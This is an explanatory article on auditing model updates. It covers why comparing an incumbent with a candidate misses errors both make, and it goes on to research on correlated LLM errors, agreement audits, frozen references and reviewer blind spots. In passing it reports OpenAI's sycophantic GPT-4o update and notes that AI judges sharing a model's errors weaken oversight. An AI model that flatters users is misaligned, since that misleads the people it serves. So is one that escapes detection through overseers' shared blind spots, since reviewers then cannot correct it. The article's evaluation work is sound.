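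On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had found no regressions, Anthropic added limits on reply length to the system prompt. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April. The earlier tests had compared the right two versions, but on too narrow a set of tasks.

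### How developers compare releases in 2026

Developers now publish many comparisons between new and earlier models, usually in a *system card* or *model card*, which describes a model's tests and limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card lists changes from Gemini 3 Flash in percentage points and marks regressions in red. Google released the model with unjustified refusals up 0.84 points and the score for the tone of refusals down 0.47. These are net changes, so they don't show the number of flips.

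For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, staff reviewed content that automated safety tests had flagged and found that the losses on those tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Separate teams that tried to provoke harmful replies found safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 3.7 Flash. As Google describes the staff review, people read only flagged content. They could therefore see a harmful reply that both versions gave, which they would miss if they reviewed only disagreements. But they would not see a harmful change that the tests failed to flag.

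Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* warns that its results come from improved evaluations and are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. When tests change this way, a developer has to run both the older and newer models on the new tests to measure the effect of an update.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports "some regressions" in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these, and with weaknesses in child safety, by changing its own app's system prompt, and is working on them in training for future models. It found a harmful difference before release and acted on it, but API customers write their own system prompts, so they can't assume the fix protects their users. Anthropic's announcement of the same models describes their overall level of misaligned behaviour as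 low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which is again only a net comparison.

These documents do not show whether developers use disagreements between versions, or between a release and its own training checkpoints, to choose what people read. Developers may do this without publishing it, and at least one, Google DeepMind, has suitable tools in its diffing agents. The documents also come from only two companies, so they are not a survey of the industry.

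Public accounts also rarely describe how reviewers spent their time, so it is impossible to calculate how much time a different selection of cases would have saved. Even OpenAI's unusually detailed account of the GPT-4o update omits how many conversations the expert testers read and whether they saw the old version's replies to the same prompts.

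## Why a comparison cannot show an error both versions make

In the message example, reviewers who label all 500 differences get Δ exactly but find none of the 300 messages that both versions get wrong. With only two categories, two wrong versions always give the same answer, so comparing them cannot distinguish a shared error from a correct agreement.

Suppose an earlier version, since retired, correctly handled 120 of the 300 messages that both versions get wrong. Those 120 are *shared regressions*, because users once got the right decision and no longer do. The other 180 are old faults. The operator should distinguish the two groups, because a mistake that an earlier version avoided is probably easier to fix than one that every version has made. But the comparison gives the same result for both groups, and for the 9,200 messages that both versions get right.

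### How an error comes to be shared

The most direct cause of a shared error is a fault that the operator has already released. When the incumbent replaced the earlier version, the two would have disagreed on the messages the update broke, and a reviewer could have caught the mistake. The operator may have released the update anyway because it fixed more messages than it broke, or because reviewers read only a sample of the differences. Later candidates are then compared with the faulty incumbent, so a candidate that repeats its mistakes agrees with it. If OpenAI had kept the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 and compared the next version only with that one, an equally sycophantic successor would have shown no change.

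An answer can also become wrong while the models stay the same. A phrase that was harmless last year may now be a slur, and both versions still accept it. This is a regression too, because users get worse decisions than before. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models without internet access. Only one correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and the researchers think the ruling was too recent for the models' training data. Running an even older version would not expose this kind of error, because that version would give the same outdated answer.

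Two versions can also acquire the same flaw separately. If both learned from the same mislabelled examples, started from the same base model or trained against the same faulty grader (the program that scores outputs during training), they will tend to make the same mistakes. Retraining the candidate from scratch on the same flawed data does not help. The flaw is a shared regression if it was introduced after the earlier version, for example by a new supplier of labels, and an old fault otherwise.

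Finally, a change may be too small for the comparison to detect. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the program that compares versions treats two predictions as equal if they are within 1% of each other. Each update lowers the prediction for a certain house by 0.9%. No comparison of consecutive versions reports a difference, but after ten updates a prediction that started out right is 8.6% too low. The same can happen with text if an automatic judge keeps rating slightly worse replies as equivalent.

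### Why no analysis of the outputs can help

No analysis of the outputs, however clever, can reveal errors that both versions make. Afrin and Shihab proved this for panels of AI judges, and their proof also applies to two versions of a model.

Let y be the true price of a house, and let e_f and e_g be the errors of the incumbent and the candidate. Their predictions are

f = y + e_f and g = y + e_g.

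Now add any amount h to both errors and subtract it from the true price:

f = (y − h) + (e_f + h) and g = (y − h) + (e_g + h).

The predictions are the same as before, and so is the difference between the errors. Suppose the incumbent predicts 300,000 and the candidate 310,000. If the true price is 305,000, the errors are −5,000 and +5,000. If the true price is 250,000, the errors are +50,000 and +60,000. Both prices fit the predictions equally well. h can be different for every house.

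When both versions make the same prediction, anything an engineer calculates from the two predictions has the same value whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot show an error. This also applies to the models' confidence and internal activity, because the models produce these without using the right answer.

The argument for categories is similar. In the message example, the table shows three possibilities for the 9,500 messages on which the versions agree.

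| Agreed messages that are wrong | Incumbent's error rate | Candidate's error rate | Δ (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 300 | 5% | 6% | 1 |
| 9,500 | 97% | 98% | 1 |

In every row, the versions produce the same 10,000 pairs of outputs and the reviewers give the same 500 labels. Nobody would believe the last row, but that is because of past experience with the incumbent, which is not part of the comparison.

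### What kind of information can help

Afrin and Shihab's result implies that finding an error both versions make requires either an "external anchor", meaning information about the right answers from another source, or extra assumptions about how the errors behave.

Human labels on some of the agreements are one such anchor. So are programs that check answers, for instance by running code against tests, and later events, such as the sale price of a house. Another model's output is not enough. Running the earlier version on the 10,000 messages would expose the 120 shared regressions, because its answers differ there, but not the 180 messages that all three versions get wrong.

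An anchor has errors of its own, and some of them look like shared errors. Suppose reviewers label all 9,500 agreements and make random mistakes on 2% of them. They will wrongly reject 184 of the 9,200 right answers and miss 6 of the 300 wrong ones, so they will report 478 shared errors instead of 300. The same rate of mistakes barely affects Δ, because the tally on the differences changes only from 300–200 to 298–202. An operator counting shared errors therefore needs more accurate labels than one measuring Δ.

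Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this and show that two anchors can separate the noise from the shared error if the anchors' own mistakes are independent. Such independence is hard to arrange. When they used AI judges from two different model families as anchors, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Averaging two such judges on open-ended prompts would not give a credible standard. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

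Assumptions can take the place of an anchor, but only if they are true. A common one is that two versions make their mistakes independently. Let a and b be the error rates of the incumbent and the candidate. In the message example, the incumbent alone is wrong on 2% of messages and the candidate alone on 3%, so independence would mean

a(1 − b) = 0.02 and b(1 − a) = 0.03.

The solution is a ≈ 2.1% and b ≈ 3.1%. Both versions would then be wrong on ab ≈ 0.06% of messages, or about 6 of the 10,000, when the actual number is 300. (The equations also have a second solution, in which both versions are nearly always wrong.)

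### How often language models make the same mistake

The number of errors a comparison misses depends on how often both versions are wrong and how often their wrong answers match. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement may bring the case to a reviewer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. If an incumbent and a candidate behaved like an average pair, comparing their answers would miss 60% of the questions both got wrong. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the wrong answers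 matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

These figures don't necessarily mean that the models work alike. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and would attract unrelated test-takers too.

The pair most like successive versions was Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which builds on a related text-only model, and Llama 3.1 70B. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched in more than 99% of their joint errors, though the two have no publicly stated connection. High accuracy is another warning sign, because more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made them.

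Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. In its simplest form, for two categories, it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

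where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. In the message example, the versions are right on 95% and 94% of messages, so independent versions would agree on 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or about 89.6%. They actually agree on 95%, which gives a score of 0.52.

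An operator can trust agreement less when the two versions' errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, both versions would be wrong on only 30 messages, and 99.7% of the answers they agreed on would be right. In the example, only 96.8% of those answers are right, hardly better than the incumbent's 95% on its own.

Two studies help separate closely related models from others. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, each with a common architecture and similar training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) had 15 small open models estimate unfamiliar quantities and measured how far each answer was from the truth.

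| Study | What the figure measures | Closely related | Different models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 97% (one pair) | 60% (all pairs) |
| Bugaud | Correlation of right-or-wrong results | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of errors in estimates | 0.91 (same model, asked twice) | 0.59 |

In each row, closely related models have more in common, but different models still share many errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of family, so in their data a model from the same family was not clearly a worse check than a model from another family.

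High correlations can have causes other than a flaw the models share. Fortuna and Bertalanič list errors in the answer key as one possibility, though an audit suggested these explained little of their result. Manrique and colleagues found that on questions about Colombian law, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But some of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not received, and one had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

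Spiro (2026) reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

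If models made different mistakes, a majority vote would correct many of them, so voting is another way to test whether they do. In the Colombian study, a vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

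Nearly all of these studies compare different models, but an operator needs to know about successive versions of one. The rate at which two versions differ sets a minimum on the errors they share. If one version is wrong on an input and the other gives the same output, both have made the same error. So if a version is wrong on a share a of inputs and the two differ on a share ρ, they make the same error on at least a − ρ of inputs. Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers, for example, were each wrong on 21.7% of images and differed on 10.4%, so they shared errors on at least 11.3% of images, more than half of each one's errors.

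The share of errors that both versions make is even higher for smaller updates. If a model is wrong on 5% of inputs and its compressed copy differs from it on 0.3%, the copy repeats at least 94% of the original's errors. The updates that are easiest to certify by comparison therefore leave nearly every existing error in place.

The bound requires an error rate from an outside source, and it can be loose. For the candidate in the message example, the bound is only 6% − 5% = 1%, or at least 100 shared errors, while the actual number is 300. To find the actual number, an operator has to measure it for the two versions being compared.

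### Programs by people who never met

Shared data and shared weights may cause model versions to make the same errors. Software engineers tried to avoid shared errors by having separate people write each version. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification and a vote decides the output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing such programs on huge numbers of inputs without checking the outputs, assuming that two programs that agreed were right.

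In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, described a test of that assumption:

1. They gave one specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.
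2. Each student received 15 example inputs with the right outputs. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that the tests would not filter out common faults.
3. The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs.
4. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

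Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault the researchers had analysed appeared at both universities. Several programmers, for example, forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people get them wrong in similar ways. They didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

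Two programs can fail on the same input and still produce different results, so a comparison would have caught some of the joint failures. The count of 1,255 joint failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where failing programs gave the same wrong output. The experiment itself relied on comparison with a reference program, so Knight and Leveson could not detect a fault that all 27 programs shared with it. They rightly note that any such fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

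The result angered supporters of N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They argued that the programs were small, the programmers were students working casually, and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the rival study counted identical faults and did not test whether failures were independent. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the rival study's specification dictated much of the design, which left less room for programs to differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities reached the same conclusion Knight and Leveson had, and one of their critics had worked on it.

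This is one side's account, but the reply on independence is convincing. The critics were right that the programs were small, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to that one task. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot settle the question for life-critical software, because the failure rates that matter are too low to measure.

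In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the attempts passed the 200 tests.

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
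| Joint failures expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Most of the agents' joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Using different agents did little to prevent identical failures. Among the programs that failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, because it corrected mistakes that only one of the three had made. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, most likely because at least two members had made the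 same mistake.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers faced the problem of shared errors when they evaluated new tests for infections such as chlamydia. The older test, growing the organism in a laboratory, missed many infections, so it was a poor standard for judging a new genetic test. Rechecking every patient with a third test took too much work, so researchers used *discrepant analysis*, in which they rechecked only the patients whose old and new results conflicted and assumed that matching results were right. Statisticians strongly criticised the method in the 1990s.

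Suppose 1,000 patients take both tests, with these results:

| | Both positive | Only new positive | Only old positive | Both negative | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infected | 130 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Not infected | 10 | 30 | 10 | 750 | 800 |

The tests conflict for 90 patients, and we can assume the third test is right for all of them. The researchers then count all 140 patients with two positive results as infected, although 10 are not, and all 770 with two negative results as uninfected, although 20 are infected. So they believe 190 patients are infected and the new test found 180 of them.

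| | True figure | Discrepant analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Infections found by the new test | 85.0% | 94.7% |
| Infections found by the old test | 70.0% | 78.9% |
| Uninfected patients cleared by the new test | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Uninfected patients cleared by the old test | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Errors by the new test | 70 | 40 |
| Errors by the old test | 80 | 50 |
| New test's errors minus old test's | −10 | −10 |

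Every accuracy figure is too high, because the 30 shared errors are missing from both tests' totals. The last row is still right, for the same reason that labelling only the differences gives the right Δ. The researchers can report that the new test makes 10 fewer errors per 1,000 patients, finds 30 more infections and raises 20 more false alarms, but not that it finds 94.7% of infections. An operator makes the same mistake by labelling only the 500 differences in the message example and reporting that the candidate has an error rate of 3%.

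Even the comparison is valid only if the researchers recheck conflicts in both directions. If they had rechecked only the 70 patients who tested positive only on the new test, and trusted the old test for the other 20, they would have counted 50 errors for the new test and 40 for the old one, so the new test would have seemed worse even though it was better.

The third test's errors must also be independent of the other two tests' errors. A second genetic test might react to the same contamination as the first. If this third test repeated 15 of the new test's 30 unshared false alarms, the researchers would count 25 errors for the new test and 65 for the old, and the new test's advantage would seem four times as large as it is.

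An AI judge that labels differences in place of a person can cause the same problem. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. If the judge shares more errors with the candidate than with the incumbent, it will favour the candidate, and Δ will be wrong even if the judge labels every difference.

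## How to review cases on which the versions agree

To find errors that both versions make, people have to review some of the cases on which the versions agree. In an *agreement audit*, they label a random sample of these cases. The operator therefore divides the review budget between the disagreements and the audit.

### Combining the two sets of labels

Let e_D be the candidate's error rate on the differences and e_A its error rate on the agreements. Its total error rate is

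(1 − ρ) × e_A + ρ × e_D.

In the message example, the candidate is wrong on 300 of the 500 differences (60%) and 300 of the 9,500 agreements (3.16%). Its total error rate is 0.95 × 0.0316 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 + 0.03, or 6%, which matches the full table. The incumbent has the same e_A, so one audit of the agreements is enough for both versions. The incumbent is wrong on only 40% of the differences, which makes its total error rate 0.03 + 0.02, or 5%.

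Suppose reviewers label all 500 differences and 300 random agreements. They should find shared errors in about nine of the 300 agreements, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.6%. The candidate's estimated total error is then 5.9%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 4.5% to 8.3%. An operator with a limit of 5% would need more labels to be sure that the candidate exceeds it.

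### When reviewers find no errors

If the error rate among cases on which the versions agree is p, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no errors in n cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 300 cases the limit is 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe.

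The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. If reviewers find no errors in 300 English messages and none in 30 Welsh ones, the limits are 1% and about 10%, but Welsh may look worse only because reviewers checked fewer messages. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They recommend combining the new result with existing knowledge, which here would include earlier audits.

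A clean audit is also weak evidence about rare, severe harms. Suppose both versions miss a death threat once in every 10,000 agreements. On a service with a million messages a day, they would miss 95 threats a day, but an audit of 300 agreements would have only a 3% chance of including one. To bound the rate at one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check 30,000 random agreements and find no missed threats.

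### Putting labels where errors matter most

Operators can do better by *stratifying*, which means dividing the agreements into groups before anyone labels them and sampling each group separately. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 agreements mention violence. A random audit of 300 agreements would include only about 16 of them, and even if reviewers found no errors in those 16, the group's error rate could be as high as 17%. If reviewers instead checked 150 of the 500 and found no errors, the upper limit would be 2%. The rule of three works for subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for the side effects of drugs.

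*Neyman allocation* is a formula for dividing labels among groups so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Each group gets labels in proportion to

N × σ,

where N is the number of cases in the group and σ is the standard deviation of their losses. For right-or-wrong scoring with error rate p, σ = √(p(1 − p)). Groups with mixed results need more labels than groups where nearly every answer is right.

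Suppose 150 of the 300 shared errors are among the 500 violent messages and 150 are among the other 9,000. Then σ is 0.46 for the violent messages and 0.13 for the others. Multiplying each group's size by its σ gives about 229 and 1,152, so the violent messages get 50 of the 300 labels. The standard error of e_A is 0.84 points, compared with 1.01 for random sampling, so this allocation needs about 30% fewer labels for the same precision.

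This treats all errors as equally bad. If a mistake about a violent message does ten times as much harm, σ for that group is ten times as large, and the best split changes from 50 and 250 to 200 and 100. The audit then estimates average harm, instead of the average error rate, as precisely as possible.

The operator doesn't know σ before labelling and has to guess it from earlier audits or from a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer each question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much the answers varied in meaning, and gave more labels per question to the groups with more variation. On benchmarks with known answers, this needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling. They deliberately kept the allocation moderate, with no group getting more than about 1.7 times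 as many labels per question as another.

The method estimates the error rate of one model. An agreement audit is the same problem, because when the versions agree there is only one output to grade. However, if the smaller model confidently makes the same mistakes as the two versions, those cases will fall into a group that gets fewer labels. The estimate will still be unbiased, because every group gets some labels, but it will be less precise.

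An AI judge could also grade all the agreements while people check a random share to correct for the judge's mistakes. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how large that share should be. In the paper's simplest version, the judge is useless if its mean squared error exceeds roughly the variance of the human grades. In the message example that variance is 3.1%, so a judge that contradicts people on more than about 3% of agreements saves nothing. The threshold is this strict because a judge that approved every message would already match people 97% of the time.

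A more accurate judge can save a lot of human review. If its verdicts differed from people's on 1% of the cases where the versions agree, and it cost a hundredth as much per case as human review, people would need to check only about 7% of the cases it graded. A less accurate judge may still help if the operator can predict which cases it is likely to get wrong and have people check those more often.

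### Keeping an old version for comparison

A *frozen reference* is an earlier version that the operator keeps unchanged and runs on the same inputs as the incumbent and the candidate. In the message example, the earlier version was right on 120 of the 300 messages that both current versions get wrong. Suppose it was wrong on 280 of the 9,200 that both get right. It then differs from them on 400 of the 9,500 messages on which they agree.

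Reviewers who labelled those 400 would find all 120 shared regressions. They would also learn that the newer versions are better overall on these 9,500 messages, since they fixed 280 errors and introduced 120. If the reviewers labelled 400 random agreements instead, they would find about 13 shared errors, about five of them regressions.

The other 9,100 agreements contain the 180 errors that all three versions make, so the operator should also audit a random sample of these agreements. To keep the comparison fair, the operator must save the earlier version's system prompt and settings along with its weights. If a supplier controls the model and retires it, the operator can compare later versions only with its saved outputs.

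### Many small losses

A frozen reference becomes more important as updates accumulate. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 5%, each of ten updates adds 0.9 percentage points, and an update passes if it adds no more than one point. Every update correctly passes, but the final model is wrong 14% of the time. Each update was compared only with the version just before it, so no comparison showed more than 0.9 points of the increase.

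Researchers who study drug trials call this kind of drift *bio-creep*. A new drug can be approved if it is not much worse than an existing one, and then become the standard for the next. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same problem for diagnostic software. In the simulation, an update could lose up to five points of sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) if it improved specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), or the reverse.

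In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved at first, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final approved version.

| What each update had to be compared with | Steady small losses | Gains, then ups and downs |
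|---|---:|---:|
| Last approved version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| First version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing only with the last version allowed sensitivity to fall by seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented that, but in the second simulation it allowed later updates to reverse much of the improvement from earlier ones. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems, but this stricter policy approves good updates more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3% under the stricter policy and 77.1% under the policy of comparing only with the last version.

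An operator can get most of this protection by keeping two references, the original version and the best one since. In December 2024, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, similarly recommended that manufacturers planning a series of AI updates test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. Manufacturers can win clearance for a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing product. If that product has changed under a pre-approved plan, the U.S. Code requires them to compare the device with the version from before those changes.

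Controlling false verdicts prevents only the drift that wrong verdicts cause. Balachandran's protocol can divide a 5% risk of error over an unlimited series of updates by giving each update a smaller share than the last, so the tenth audit needs roughly twice as many labels as the first. With 95% probability, the protocol never certifies an update that loses a point or more. Balachandran describes this as ruling out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense". But all ten verdicts in the example above were right, so this control would not have prevented the drift there.

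The operator could instead allow each of the ten updates to lose only a tenth of a point. But the number of labels needed grows with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerance, so at a ρ of 5% each audit would need about 100 times as many labels as at a tolerance of one point. Keeping the one-point tolerance and adding a comparison with the frozen reference takes fewer labels. Even if the tenth version differs from the reference on 15% of inputs, certifying a total loss below one point takes only about nine times as many labels as one ordinary audit.

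Feng and colleagues assume that the mix of patients stays the same. Their strictest policies performed poorly when the better version changed from one period to the next. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses that harder problem. An operator whose traffic changes should run the frozen reference on current inputs, because the reference's old scores may no longer apply.

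### Other ways to find shared errors

A model from another company can serve the same purpose as a frozen reference. Suppose it disagrees with both versions on 600 of the 9,500 messages on which they agree, and is right on 150 of those. Reviewers who read the 600 messages would find one error in every four, and half of all the errors the versions share. They would miss the other half because models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Agreement among all three models therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct, and the random audit has to cover the remaining 8,900 messages.

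*Metamorphic tests* can find errors without a second model by checking a known relation between inputs and outputs, such as the rule that changing the recipient's name should not change whether a message is abusive. If a version flags "I know where you live, Anna" but accepts "I know where you live, Omar", at least one of the two decisions is wrong. A program can run thousands of these tests without labels, and reviewers then read only the failures.

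These tests can expose a fault in both versions, but they detect only inconsistency, so a version that accepts a new slur no matter whose name comes with it will pass. The relation that a test assumes must also be true. For example, a test can't assume that the right answer stays the same when "dog" is replaced with "sister" in "I'm going to put my dog down."

### Errors that reviewers miss

The calculations above assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. When a medical study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of cases.

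Planted faults help estimate how many errors reviewers miss. The operator mixes 40 outputs known to be wrong into the audit without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers reject 32 of them, their detection rate is 80%. If they also find nine errors among the real cases, the estimated total is about 11. At the same detection rate, the upper limit on the error rate after an audit of 300 cases that finds no errors rises from 1% to 1.25%. Reviewers may do better on planted faults than on real ones, especially if someone invented the faults to be clearly wrong. Errors from past audits are more realistic, but they include only errors that a reviewer noticed.

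Another way to estimate missed errors is *capture–recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For an audit, two reviewers read the same cases independently. If they find a and b errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

a × b / m.

Suppose the 300 audited agreements contain nine errors, and two reviewers each find six of them, including four that both find. The second reviewer finds four of the first reviewer's six, a detection rate of two-thirds, so the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. Together they find eight, which suggests that they missed one.

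The method assumes that one reviewer's chance of spotting an error does not depend on whether the other spotted it. If three of the nine messages contain a slur that neither reviewer knows, and both reviewers find the other six, the estimate is 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, as if they had missed nothing. The estimate is too low whenever reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so it helps to pair people with different backgrounds. With counts this small, the estimate is also very rough.

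Reviewers may also reject correct answers. At the 2% rate of mistakes assumed earlier, an audit of 300 cases would produce only about 15 rejections, so a more expert reviewer can recheck them all.

### The review form

For free text, the review form should ask reviewers to grade both replies against a written standard as well as say which is better. Suppose a shop's chatbot used to give customers the wrong deadline for returns, and the new version gives the same wrong deadline more politely. If the form asks only which reply is better, reviewers may all choose the new one even though both are unacceptable.

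| Question | What the operator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Does this reply meet the standard? | The error rate of each version |
| If not, how serious is the problem? | Whether a few severe errors outweigh many small ones |
| Which reply is better, or are they equal? | Changes in quality between two acceptable replies, or two unacceptable ones |
| Why? | Patterns that engineers can investigate |

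Reviewers shouldn't know which version is new, because they may expect it to be better or look harder for faults in it. The software can hide this by labeling the replies A and B in random order for each case. Reviewers also shouldn't know when two versions gave the same answer, since this could make them more willing to accept it. One way to hide agreement is to mix the audit cases with cases on which the versions differ and have reviewers grade each reply on its own. They see pairs and state preferences only after they finish grading.

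The form needs a "can't tell" option, but cases marked that way should go to another reviewer instead of being dropped from the results. The software should also record each case's probability of selection, which the operator needs for importance weighting, and hide it from the reviewers.

### Dividing 600 labels

The best way to split review between cases where the versions differ and cases where they agree depends on what the operator wants to know. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) similarly separate two goals in testing a single model. To estimate the model's average performance, their system chooses the inputs that most reduce uncertainty about the average. To find failures, it chooses inputs where the model seems likely to fail or where the system is very uncertain.

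Suppose the message operator runs both versions on 100,000 messages, with the same proportions as before. The versions disagree on 5,000 of them, and reviewers have time for 600 labels. The operator may want to detect that the candidate is worse than the incumbent (Δ is one point), or to certify that the candidate's total error, which is actually 6%, is below a limit of 8%.

Agreements contribute nothing to Δ, so to detect the regression all 600 labels should go to differences. To certify total error, the operator can use Neyman allocation with the differences and agreements as the two groups. The shares are in proportion to

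ρ × √(e_D(1 − e_D)) = 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.024 for differences, and

(1 − ρ) × √(e_A(1 − e_A)) = 0.95 × 0.175 = 0.166 for agreements.

That gives 77 labels to differences and 523 to agreements. The table compares these splits with some alternatives at 95% confidence, assuming the operator checks the result only once.

| Differences / agreements | Standard error of Δ (points) | Standard error of total error (points) | Chance of detecting the regression | Chance of certifying error below 8% |
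|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 / 0 | 0.20 | unknown | over 99% | 0% |
| 300 / 300 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 97% | 66% |
| 200 / 400 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 89% | 76% |
| 77 / 523 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 54% | 82% |
| Random messages (about 30 / 570) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 29% | 66% |

The best split for one aim is poor for the other. An operator who puts all the labels on differences is almost sure to detect the regression but can't certify the candidate's quality. If 523 labels go to agreements, the chance of detecting the regression is little better than even. A split of 200 and 400 is a reasonable compromise for an operator with both aims. An even split estimates total error as precisely as labeling 600 random messages would, and Δ about three times as precisely.

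The operator doesn't know e_A and e_D beforehand, so reviewers can start with 50 labels of each kind, and the operator can use the results to divide the other 500. To avoid bias, the operator should fix this division at that point and not adjust it as more results come in.

The smaller the update, the larger the share of labels that should go to agreements. If a compressed copy differs from the original on only 0.3% of inputs and the tolerance is half a point, the operator can certify without any labels that the copy is at most slightly worse. All 600 labels can then go to the agreements, where nearly all of the copy's errors are likely to be.
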